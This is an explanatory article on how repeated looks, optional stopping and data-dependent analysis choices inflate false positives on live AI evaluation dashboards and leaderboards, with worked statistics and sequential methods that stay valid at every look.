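# Optional stopping and forking paths in continuously updated AI evaluation dashboards

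## What live evaluation dashboards show and how chance findings arise

Developers and outside researchers evaluate an AI model by giving it a set of questions or tasks and scoring the output. They used to publish the scores mostly in papers and release notes, which are dated and then left unchanged. Many now also publish them on live dashboards, which are web pages that an operator updates as new runs, models or prompts come in, with no fixed end.

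AI models produce their output partly at random, so the same model given the same prompt twice may pass once and fail once. Scores therefore vary even when the model hasn't changed, and a person who watches a chart for long enough will see movements that look like real changes. Psychologists and statisticians worked out much of what we know about this problem before such dashboards existed, while debating why so many published experiments failed when other teams repeated them.

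### Three kinds of dashboard

Mercor runs a leaderboard that ranks models on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test in which models connect systems or find faults in them. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives the standings for June 9, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points. The next four models scored between 45.3% and 40.8%, each with a margin of a little over 6 points. Luck in the runs cannot plausibly explain a 20-point lead, but a new set of runs could easily change the order of the four models behind it.

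A tracker follows one product from day to day. LiveNerf, an open-source project, began measuring Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on September 24, 2026, about two and a half days after its release, to test the common complaint that companies quietly make models worse after launch. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes how the developer screened 2,336 questions by giving the model four tries at each. The model got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time, which makes them nearly useless for detecting a small change. The developer kept 78 that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and has tested it on the same 78 every day since. Accuracy was 58.4% over the first ten days, 59.2% over the next ten and 57.1% over the last ten, and neither later figure crossed the threshold for declaring a change.

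Other dashboards track how models behave over months or years. AI Watchman, for example, records which social and political topics models refuse to handle. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They built it from 421 topics in 52 categories, matched to 3,121 Wikipedia pages. The system sends a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page, and counts an explicit failure to repeat the text as a refusal. A public website plots one line per category over time. In the summer of 2025, overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 3.9% for the older GPT-4.1. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for such systems because companies change models without notice, and nobody can go back and ask last month's model a new question.

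In the week of September 2, 2025, the abortion line on AI Watchman's chart for GPT-5 jumped from 0% to 20%, while the Texas legislature was debating and passing a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. Two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", accounted for the whole jump. The system sent each prompt only once per round, so readers could not tell from the chart whether the jump reflected a new policy or chance results on those two pages.

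A similar spike appeared on GPT-4.1 about a week later, and Dai and colleagues reran several prompts 100 times each on that model. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, and never refused "Skilled worker", the control. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular runs had recorded no refusal of that page. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had likely increased. The reruns are good evidence that GPT-4.1 was refusing such pages in September, but weaker evidence that its refusal rate had changed, because there were no 100-run results from August for comparison. Even at a steady refusal rate of 88%, a single run would record no refusal about one time in eight. Metaxa and Engler later reported that GPT-5's rate had returned to its baseline a week after the jump, and that a prompt needs 15 to 25 repeats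 to give a reliable result.

### How a dashboard differs from a published study

Unlike a published study, a dashboard often has no last day of data collection, and an operator who has planned one can change it. LiveNerf's developer planned to collect data for 30 days, then extended the series to 45.

The operator can also change the method while results accumulate. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, maintains a page of models' "time horizons". A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts that the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists 17 dated updates between March 2025 and May 2026. During that time METR moved from version 1.0 of its measurements to version 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake that had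 affected its figures. METR also warns that it may skip some model releases. These steps are all reasonable and disclosed, but a reader who compares a screenshot from February 2026 with the page in April is comparing figures calculated in different ways.

A change in testing method can by itself move a line on a dashboard. In GPT-4.1's first round on AI Watchman, the stated reason for 103 of 166 refusals was the length of the text. From August 15, 2025, Dai and colleagues shortened the text after such a refusal and tried again, which turned some refusals into answers with no change in the model.

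Readers also choose when to open the page, which models or categories to select, and whether to tell anyone what they saw. AI Watchman has six charts with up to 52 lines on each, about 300 in all, and a visitor will naturally click on the line that has just moved. Researchers select results in this way too, but a reviewer can ask them about it, whereas nobody counts what visitors to a website looked at before one of them posted a chart.

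### The statistics of one pass rate

Suppose a model has long passed a test half the time, and an operator now runs the test 100 times. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of a pass, the share of passes in *n* runs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate. For 50 passes in 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the observed share, here from roughly 40% to 60%. If the operator repeated the 100 runs many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

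Suppose 61 of the 100 runs pass. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means the true rate is still 50%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed. Here that is the probability of 61 or more passes or 39 or fewer, which is 0.035. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so 61 passes are significant but 60, with a p-value of 0.057, are not. A p-value of 0.035 means that an unchanged model would give a result this extreme 3.5% of the time, not that there is a 3.5% chance the model is unchanged.

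The false positive rate is the probability that a procedure indicates an effect when there is none. For a single test planned in advance, a threshold of 0.05 keeps this rate at or below 5%.

Comparing two measured rates takes more data than comparing one with a known value, because both measurements contain noise. The difference between two batches of 100 runs, each with a pass rate near 50%, has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point gap is unremarkable. On Mercor's leaderboard, the second and fifth models were 4.5 points apart, while their combined margin was about 9 points, assuming independent results. Both models worked on the same tasks, which usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise. LiveNerf's drop of 1.5 points in its third ten-day window had a standard error of 1.8 points, so it was smaller than the typical chance movement.

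### Optional stopping, forking paths and p-hacking

The 5% ceiling depends on someone having fixed the test and the amount of data beforehand. A dashboard allows many looks, which are inspections of the results at which someone could stop, continue or announce a finding. Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data or when to report. An operator who finds a p-value of 0.08 after 100 runs, adds 100 more and tests again has a second chance of getting a false positive, and further looks raise the false positive rate more. LiveNerf's extension to 45 days would be optional stopping if the lack of a finding prompted it, but NinjaHawk gives no reason for the extension.

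P-hacking means trying several analyses or samples and reporting the one that gives the desired result, knowingly or not. Forking paths is a broader concept that covers the many defensible design and analysis choices researchers could have made differently if the data had looked different.

Such choices can decide which model ranks higher. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recently moved its dashboard from one coding benchmark to a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, and tests every model there with the same scaffold, the software that lets a model issue commands to a computer. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.7% with that scaffold and GPT-5.4 scores 50.5%. The developers themselves report 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4, which reverses the order. There are respectable arguments both for a uniform scaffold and for letting each model use the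 tools that suit it, but the choice becomes a problem when an analyst makes it after seeing both sets of scores.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that the problem can arise with a single test if the data guided the choice of test. They write a test as *T*(*y*; *φ*), where *y* is the data and *φ* stands for the decisions about exclusions, coding and which comparison to make. If the researcher fixes *φ* in advance, the p-value has its usual meaning. A researcher who goes fishing computes the test under many values of *φ* and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers neither fix *φ* in advance nor go fishing. They compute a single test but would have computed a different one if the data had been different, so *φ* depends on the data and the test becomes *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)).

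Suppose a chart has two independent lines, the refusal rates in English and in Chinese, and neither underlying rate has changed. An analyst sees which line has moved further from its usual level and tests only that one, at the 5% threshold. Although the analyst runs only one test and hides nothing, the result is significant whenever either line has moved far enough, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With 52 independent lines to choose from, the probability is 93%.

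Counting the analyses is therefore not enough to establish that a p-value is valid. In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had conducted and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed but called this insufficient, since a valid p-value also depends on the analyses the researcher would have done on other data. Researchers can make such data-dependent choices without seeking a particular result. Rubin (2017), in a paper on the garden of forking paths, gives the example of a researcher who drops an item from a questionnaire if it makes the answers less consistent with one another. The analysis forks at this point because whether the researcher drops the item depends on the sample.

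Gelman and Loken concede that it may seem unfair to criticize people for what they would have done in circumstances that never arose. They reply that anyone who uses a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning, because a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur. They also regret the spread of the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking", which suggest deliberate searching and so reassure researchers who know they ran only one analysis.

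Gelman and Loken discuss a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that students could foresee the position of erotic pictures on a screen. Bem told critics that he had set this hypothesis in advance. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt him, but they pointed out that better results with the other pictures, or a difference between men and women, would have fit his theory just as well. A loose hypothesis about a dashboard can also fit many different results. "The company adjusts its model to political pressure" fits a rise or a fall in refusals, on any of dozens of topics, in any week with a relevant headline. Dai and colleagues present their abortion and Israel findings as starting points for investigation, and a pattern found this way can support little more than that.

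Multiplicity matters most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. Gelman and Loken write that it would not be a huge problem if differences were large and noise was low. Fable 5's 20-point lead is a result of that kind.

### How much flexibility adds

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how common liberties in data collection and analysis affect the false positive rate. For each scenario, they drew 15,000 random samples from a distribution with no real effect, starting from a design with two groups of 20 observations each. They counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was statistically significant.

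| Liberty taken | False positives at the 5% threshold | At the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding 10 observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Running three conditions and comparing any two or all three | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Two outcomes and added observations | 14.4% | 3.3% |
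| The same, with the gender adjustments | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four liberties | 60.7% | 21.5% |

A researcher who used all four liberties would find a nonexistent effect more than half the time. A stricter threshold of 1% lowers that rate to 21.5%, which is still more than twenty times the nominal rate. All four have close equivalents on a dashboard: scoring answers in two ways, adding runs, splitting results by language, and trying three prompts. The percentages do not carry over to dashboards, because they depend on the small groups and on the correlation of 0.5 that Simmons and colleagues assumed between the two outcomes. They thought their estimates might be conservative, since they had left out other practices such as excluding some participants. They also cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted deciding when to stop collecting data based on interim results.

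Simmons and colleagues showed that false positives can arise with real data too. They had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that those who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040), which the song could not have caused. Everything in the write-up was true and the statistical test was legitimate, but the write-up did not mention the flexibility that produced the false result.

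How often such results get into print is harder to establish. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals, using the original materials where available and samples large enough to detect the reported effects. Of the original studies 97% had significant results, against 36% of the replications. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Other yardsticks gave other answers:

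- 47% of the original effects lay inside the replication's 95% interval.
- The replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated.
- 68% remained significant when the collaboration pooled old and new data, on the assumption that the original results were unbiased.

These figures do not isolate the effect of forking paths. Journals' preference for positive results also inflates published effects, and some replications will have missed a real effect or differed from the original in a way that mattered. Original studies with stronger statistical evidence replicated more often, as one would expect if many of the weaker results were significant only by chance.

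Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that the cost of recruiting and paying participants limited how often psychologists reran experiments, and that experiments on AI models largely lack this limit because testing another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, while the choices of model, prompt, sampling settings and scoring rule multiply into thousands of combinations. Conventional benchmarks are just as cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and metrics leave less to choose. Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy, meaning a time-stamped public record of the hypotheses and methods made before the data exist. Without such a record, a paper or web page can present one prompt and one model, and a reader cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

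## How repeated looks at live results inflate error rates

An operator who tests at the 5% threshold after every new batch, and plans to announce the first significant result, has a false positive rate above 5%, because each look is another chance to be wrong. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* explains this with 40 data sets about an effect that does not exist. About two of the 40 will look significant by chance. If the researchers add a participant to each data set and test again, about two will again look significant, but they may not be the same two. The error rate at each look is still 5%, but the number of data sets that have looked significant at least once keeps growing.

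### Two equal models and ten looks

Suppose two models each pass half of all possible test items, independently of each other. An operator gives both models the same items and tests for a difference after every 100 items, up to 1,000. The gap between the two pass rates after *n* items has a standard error of √(0.5/*n*), and it is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. That threshold is 13.9 percentage points after 100 items, 8.0 points after 300 and 4.4 points after 1,000.

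The first look gives a false positive 5% of the time. The second adds only 3.3 percentage points, because half of its data are the 100 items from the first look and the two tests usually give the same result. The third look adds 2.4 points, and later ones add less. By the tenth look, the probability of at least one false positive is about 19%.

In 100 evaluations of this kind, about 19 would show a significant gap at some look, but only about 5 would show one at 1,000 items. In the other 14 or so, more data would have removed the false alarm. Suppose the first model has passed 25 more items than the second after 300 items, a significant gap of 8.3 points, and the operator stops and announces a winner. Neither model would have had an advantage over the next 700 items, so the lead would on average have stayed at 25 items, or 2.5 points out of 1,000 items. The gap would have had about a one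 in six chance of still being significant at the end.

In practice, the same items tend to be hard for different models, so smaller gaps than in this example would be significant. The 19% would not change, because it depends only on how many standard errors the gap reaches and on how much the data overlap between looks.

### The error rate by number of looks

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated these probabilities in 1969. Statisticians already knew that repeated testing raised the error rate, but not by how much. Their questions included how likely a significant result is within the first 50 tests, and whether the problem becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. The table gives their results for normally distributed data, with a test at the 5% level after each equal batch. The last column shows what the rate would be if every look used only new data.

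| Looks | Chance of at least one false positive, accumulating data | The same, if each look used only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

Most of the increase in the error rate comes from the early looks. Five looks nearly triple the rate, while going from 50 looks to 100 adds only 5 percentage points. The last column applies to dashboards that test each week's runs separately and discard the old ones. False alarms build up much faster on these dashboards because the looks share no data.

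Pass-or-fail data give somewhat lower rates when the first looks come very early. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reports error rates of 5.5% after 10 pairs, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100 for an exact test repeated after every pair of observations. The first five looks cannot produce an error because even five wins out of five give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625.

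Simulations of realistic tests agree with the table. A tutorial from freeCodeCamp simulates a company testing a new feature of an AI assistant that makes no difference. Each day, 60 users with the feature and 60 without it try to complete a task, and the company runs a test on all the data so far. In 1,000 simulated experiments of 30 days each, daily testing gave a false positive in 30.2% of experiments, compared with 4.2% for a single test on day 30.

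### Why a fixed threshold eventually fails

If data collection never ends, the probability of a false positive rises to 100%. Let *S*ₙ be the first model's lead, in items, after *n* items, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of the difference on one item. The test statistic is |*S*ₙ|/(*σ*√*n*), the lead measured in standard errors, and the result is significant whenever it exceeds 1.96. If the two models are equal, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that, with probability 1, the statistic repeatedly comes close to √(2 ln ln *n*) and in the limit does not exceed that curve. Because the curve grows without bound, the statistic eventually passes 1.96.

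The curve grows slowly, passing 1.96 at about 920 items and reaching only 2.3 at a million, but it has no upper limit, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number. An operator who requires 3 standard errors instead of 1.96 will wait much longer for a false positive, but will still get one if the page stays up forever.

Less formally, when the data grow a hundredfold, 99% of them are new, and the test statistic has a correlation of only 0.1 with its earlier value. Each hundredfold increase therefore adds a nearly independent 5% chance of a false positive, and an operator who never stops looking is certain to get one eventually. The rate in the table rises so slowly because each new chance requires a hundred times as much data as the last.

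No dashboard runs forever, so the table shows the practical risk. But the theorem rules out setting a single stricter threshold and then checking the results any number of times, indefinitely. For a threshold to keep working, it has to rise as the data accumulate.

### Exaggerated gaps at an early stop

Early stopping also distorts results when one model is better. Suppose the first model passes 52% of items and the second 48%, a true gap of 4 points. After 100 items, a gap must reach about 14 points to be significant, so anyone who stops there on a significant result reports a gap at least three times the true size. About 9% of evaluations stop this way. In roughly one in fifteen of these early stops, the worse model is ahead. In the rest, the better model's reported lead averages about 17 points.

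If the operator reports only significant gaps, a single test at 1,000 items also exaggerates them, but much less. The significant leads average about 6 points. The abstract of *SNOOP* (2006), a program that demonstrates the effects of premature testing, describes the same two problems. Peeking produces false positives when there is no effect and exaggerates the effect when there is one.

On a dashboard, the exaggeration can cause a second false finding. If an operator announces a 17-point lead after 100 items and keeps testing, the gap will probably shrink towards 4 points over the following weeks. People who remember the announcement may think the leading model has become worse or the other has improved, when neither has changed.

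### Extending only the close comparisons

Some operators never stop early but add data when a result is close. This is still optional stopping, because whether a comparison continues depends on its results. The practice can look diligent, since the extra effort goes where the uncertainty is greatest, but a comparison that reaches significance by luck never gets the extra data that might have corrected it.

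*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* describes how peer reviewers encourage optional stopping. They often ask authors to add participants when a p-value is 0.07, to see whether the result becomes significant, but almost never when it is 0.03, to see whether the result stops being significant. Over many experiments, such requests make effects look larger and easier to replicate than they are.

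The added risk can be small if the rule for adding items is narrow. Suppose an operator plans 1,000 items, adds 500 only if the p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10, and then stops regardless of the result. The false positive rate is about 6%. If the operator adds the 500 items after any nonsignificant result, the rate is 7.7%, the same figure that Simmons and colleagues found for researchers who enlarged their groups by half. Under the narrow rule, the rate cannot exceed 10% however many items the operator adds, because only results that start with a p-value below 0.10 can end up significant.

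*Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* argues that adding data only when a result is already close to significance causes a modest, bounded increase in false positives. It makes this argument in defence of experimental biologists, who in its author's experience do not keep adding data regardless of how far they are from significance. The same reasoning applies to an evaluation with one planned extension and a written rule for it. It doesn't apply to a leaderboard whose operator keeps adding items until the top two models separate, because that rule neither restricts extensions to results near significance nor limits their number.

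### Six tied models on a simulated leaderboard

A leaderboard compares many models at once, which adds a second source of error. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured how much repeated looks matter in that setting. They note that evaluation is expensive, so operators stop early when the ranking seems clear and continue when two models seem close.

In Khosravi and Huo's first experiment, six simulated models with the same true accuracy, 60.2%, answered 2,000 items. The items varied in difficulty, so an item that was hard for one model tended to be hard for the others. The six models form 15 pairs, and either model in a pair could be falsely called better, so there were 30 possible false claims. Khosravi and Huo used a standard method, Holm's correction, to hold the family-wise error rate at 5%. This is the probability of making at least one false claim among the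 30. They recalculated the ranking after every ten items, for a total of 200 looks, and counted a run as wrong if any look produced a false claim. They repeated the simulation 5,000 times.

The correction requires stronger evidence for each claim and can be used with different tests. Khosravi and Huo tried the exact McNemar test and the paired z-test. The exact McNemar test uses only the items on which two models' results differ and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each item were decided by a fair coin toss. The paired z-test approximates the same calculation with a normal distribution.

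| True accuracies of the six models | Wrong runs, exact test | Wrong runs, z-test |
|---|---|---|
| All tied, one planned look | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| All tied, 200 looks | 30% | 51% |
| Two tied pairs, 200 looks | 9.7% | 18% |
| No exact ties, some gaps of 0.4 points, 200 looks | 4.6% | 11.7% |

With one planned look, both methods meet the 5% target. With 200 looks, they produce a false claim in a third to a half of all runs, because they correct for the number of models but not for the number of looks.

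Khosravi and Huo conclude from the single-look results that monitoring alone causes the increase, not the normal approximation. This is clearly right for the exact test but doubtful for the z-test, because a single look after 2,000 items does not test the approximation after ten. Suppose one model passes five of the first ten items that the other fails, and their results on the remaining five are identical. The z-test gives a lead of at least 3 standard errors and a p-value of about 0.001, which is small enough to pass Holm's correction. The exact p-value is 1 in 32, which is far too large to pass. Some of the 51% probably comes from early looks like this one, so the 30% is the better estimate of the effect of looking by itself. An operator who uses the z-test from the first few items gets extra errors from both the repeated looks and the approximation.

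The error rates in the last two rows are lower because a false claim is likely only between models that are tied or nearly tied. When there is a real gap, the data soon favor the better model. With two tied pairs, luck can easily produce only four claims instead of 30, but the correction is still strict enough for all 30. In the near-tie case, the exact test's error rate even stays just under 5%. Repeated looks therefore do much less harm when a leaderboard's models are well spread out. But readers tend to care most about the order of the top few models, which are often close together. Khosravi and Huo's own method, which is valid at every look, was wrong in 1.6% of runs with all six models tied.

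### Readers stop too

Operators can prevent optional stopping on their side by fixing the number of items in advance, waiting until the end and reporting whatever they find. This does not protect readers if the page is public in the meantime, because they can still stop at an interim result.

A reader who checks a leaderboard every day and posts a screenshot when one model pulls ahead has used a stopping rule, even though data collection continues. The post shows the gap when it looked largest, so the gap is exaggerated in the way described above. The claim also has the error rate of repeated looks rather than a single one. The screenshot will still show the exaggerated gap after later results correct the dashboard.

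The error rate can rise even if nobody looks twice. Suppose ten people each open the page once during the evaluation of the two equal models, the first after 100 items, the second after 200 and so on, and post only if they see a significant gap. Each has a 5% chance of seeing one, which is the test's nominal error rate, but the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. A reader who comes across such a post cannot tell it apart from the result of a single planned test.

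An operator therefore needs to consider who can see interim results as well as when the evaluation ends. Miller, whose work on web experiments appears below, advised software companies to hide significance levels until an experiment was over, and to consider hiding the current estimate too. This advice is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a live dashboard. The main alternative is to publish intervals that stay valid however often people check them.

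The frequencies above describe how often a given procedure leads to a false announcement, and anyone can check them by simulation. They hold even if, as many Bayesian statisticians argue, the reasons for stopping do not change the evidence in the data.

### How often people stop on the data

Many psychologists have admitted to optional stopping. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) emailed an anonymous survey to 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and received 2,155 responses. They told some respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by a scoring formula, and used the others as a control group.

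In the control group, 55.9% said they had at some time decided whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant, as did 58.0% of those given an incentive for honesty. Fewer admitted to stopping earlier than planned because they had found the result they were looking for (15.6% in the control group and 22.5% with the incentive). The incentive clearly increased admissions of early stopping but hardly changed admissions of extending data collection, which suggests that respondents felt little need to hide the latter. Most of those who admitted to either practice called it defensible.

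Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues (2017), in *Questionable research practices among italian research psychologists*, put the same questions to members of the Italian Association of Psychology. Of those who answered, 53.2% had extended data collection after looking at their results and 10.4% had stopped early. Among those who had never extended a study this way, only 28% called the practice indefensible. Agnoli and colleagues infer that many respondents did not know how it affects the statistics.

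These surveys counted people who had used a practice at least once, so they do not show what share of studies it affected. In a smaller survey that John and colleagues ran at a conference, 64% of those who admitted to a questionable practice had used it only once or twice. Response rates were also low, at 36% in the United States and 24% in Italy.

Online A/B tests are a closer parallel to AI dashboards. In these tests, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and compares, for example, how many buy something. The results usually appear on a live page. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, warned that such dashboards invite misuse. He considered a company that tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result, or after 150 observations if there is none. If the page has a conversion rate of 50% and the new version makes no difference,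 the company will find a significant effect 26.1% of the time. At least one software package at the time had code for stopping experiments automatically in this way.

In *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) observed the behavior directly. They obtained daily records of 2,101 experiments that customers of the testing company Optimizely started in April 2014. Customers could check the dashboard and end an experiment at any time. By default, the dashboard labelled a version a "winner" when its chance of beating the original reached 95% and a "loser" when it fell to 5%. These thresholds are equivalent to a two-sided test at the 10% level.

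Experiments just above a significance threshold are almost identical to those just below it, so a jump in stopping at the threshold is good evidence that the threshold caused it. Berman and colleagues estimated that 57% of experimenters whose results came near the 10% level stopped because of it. In a later version, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), they put the figure at about 73% for positive effects.

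They also estimated the false discovery rate, the share of significant results that are really null. It was 33% without this kind of stopping and 42% with it (40% in the later version). The rate was high even without such stopping because about three quarters of the tested changes had no effect. Experimenters with very large effects, positive or negative, were more likely to continue than those with small ones, which does not fit the simple picture of people stopping when they see a big gap.

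Data from another company suggest otherwise. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* analyzes 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on a large US platform and finds essentially no evidence of p-hacking. An earlier version, *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020), describes a dashboard that moved a result from a "pending" section to an "actionable" one, in a different color, as soon as its p-value fell below 0.05. Final p-values did not cluster just below 0.05, as they would have if firms had stopped their experiments at that moment. Simulations indicated that the method would have detected even a modest amount of stopping at the threshold.

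The Optimizely study has the better data because it follows each experiment day by day, while the other study has only the final p-values. If a firm saw the "actionable" label on Tuesday and stopped on Friday, the label's influence would be hard to detect from the final p-value, which would have drifted in the meantime. Such delays are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies' results, since the Optimizely study found an immediate reaction. The studies may also have differed in their customers, how experienced those customers were, and which measures they cared about.

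*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* suggests that firms may learn from experience and have a financial reason to avoid false results. A shop that adopts a useless change mainly misleads itself. A developer who announces a lucky lead, or a reader who posts one, gains attention and loses little if the lead disappears, so their incentives are closer to those of the psychologists. How often this happens on AI leaderboards is unknown. Khosravi and Huo describe early stopping there as normal practice, but they did not count cases.

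## Statistical methods that stay valid at every look

An operator who looks at results more than once needs a stricter threshold than 1.96 standard errors. How much stricter depends on what the operator can fix in advance. Statisticians first solved the problem for a small number of planned looks, because the committees that oversee clinical trials meet a few times during a trial to decide whether to continue it. Later methods are anytime-valid, meaning their error guarantee holds at all sample sizes at once, and so under any stopping rule.

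### Looks planned in advance

A group-sequential design has a planned series of looks, with a threshold for each. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same threshold every time, set high enough to keep the error rate over the whole series at 5%. For ten equally spaced looks, the threshold is 2.555 standard errors, or a p-value of about 0.011. In the earlier example of two models that each pass half of all items, an operator using this design could announce a winner if the gap exceeded 18.1 percentage points after 100 items or 5.7 points after 1,000. A single planned test at 1,000 items needs a gap of 4.4 points.

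Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and then falls. With ten looks, the threshold at look *k* is 2.087 × √(10/*k*) standard errors, which is 6.6 at the first look and 2.1 at the last. Stopping after 100 items would require a gap of 47 points, so it practically never happens. Because early stops are so rare, the last look is almost as sensitive as a single planned test. This suits an operator who expects to finish the evaluation but wants the option to stop if the result is overwhelming. It also prevents most of the very early stops, which exaggerate gaps the most.

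Both designs fix the number and spacing of the looks. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, needs only a schedule for using up the 5% error budget as the data come in. Suppose the schedule uses the budget in proportion to the number of items, and the operator first looks after 200 of 1,000. This look may use one percentage point, which gives a threshold of 2.58 standard errors. If the next look comes after 700 items, the operator sets its threshold so that the two looks together use 3.5 points. The operator can look at any time, as long as the results don't influence the timing.

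The operator must still fix the total number of items in advance. If that total is 1,000 and the result narrowly misses significance, no error budget is left for another test at item 1,001. The operator of a live dashboard would therefore have to divide the evaluation into separate rounds or use a method that needs no fixed total.

### From two hypotheses to unlimited looks

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, has no fixed sample size. It compares two exact hypotheses through the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. To compare two models, the test can use only the items on which their results differ, counting an item as a win if the first model passes it. One hypothesis could be that the models are equal, so each of these items has a 50% chance of being a win, and the other that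 the chance is 60%. Each win then multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each loss multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The test ends when the ratio reaches an upper or lower limit.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that this test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with the same error rates (recounted in Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, 2026). But the operator has to specify the alternative hypothesis in advance, without knowing whether a new model will win 60% of the differing items or 52%.

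The mixture sequential probability ratio test, which grew out of work by Herbert Robbins, avoids this choice by averaging the ratio over many possible gaps. A common version weights the gaps by a normal distribution centered on zero with standard deviation *τ*. Let *σ*² be the variance of the score difference on one item and let *r* = *nτ*²/*σ*². After *n* items, the averaged ratio exceeds 20, the threshold for a 5% error rate, when the gap is larger than

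√((1 + 1/*r*)(2 ln 20 + ln(1 + *r*))) standard errors.

In the two-model example with *τ* set to 5 points, the threshold is 4.4 standard errors after 100 items. It falls to about 3.0 and then rises slowly, reaching 3.5 after 100,000 items. This slow rise, which a fixed threshold lacks, allows the operator to continue indefinitely. The operator fixes only *τ*, and a poor choice makes the test slower but not invalid.

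| Method | What the operator fixes in advance | Gap needed after 100 items | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | Number of items | No test | No test | 4.4 points |
| Pocock, ten looks | Number and spacing of looks | 18.1 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, ten looks | Number and spacing of looks | 46.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Mixture test | Typical gap, here 5 points | 31.0 | 10.1 | 6.8 |

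All four rows rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for pass-or-fail data in the first few dozen items. The betting tests described below do not require this approximation.

### Intervals that readers can check every day

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes a general way to build one for a single model's accuracy. The evaluator runs a separate anytime-valid test of each possible accuracy from 0 to 1 and keeps the values that have not been rejected so far. The test of the true accuracy has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it, so all the intervals contain the true accuracy at once with at least 95% probability.

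After 1,000 items, the mixture test gives an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points for the gap between two models, compared with plus or minus 4.4 for an ordinary 95% interval. If a dashboard showed the wider interval every day and ten readers checked it on ten different days, the chance that any of them would see an interval that missed the true gap would be at most 5%.

The estimate in the middle of the interval still exaggerates the lead on average when a reader stops because the lead is large. The interval accounts for this but the estimate does not, so readers who stop early should quote both.

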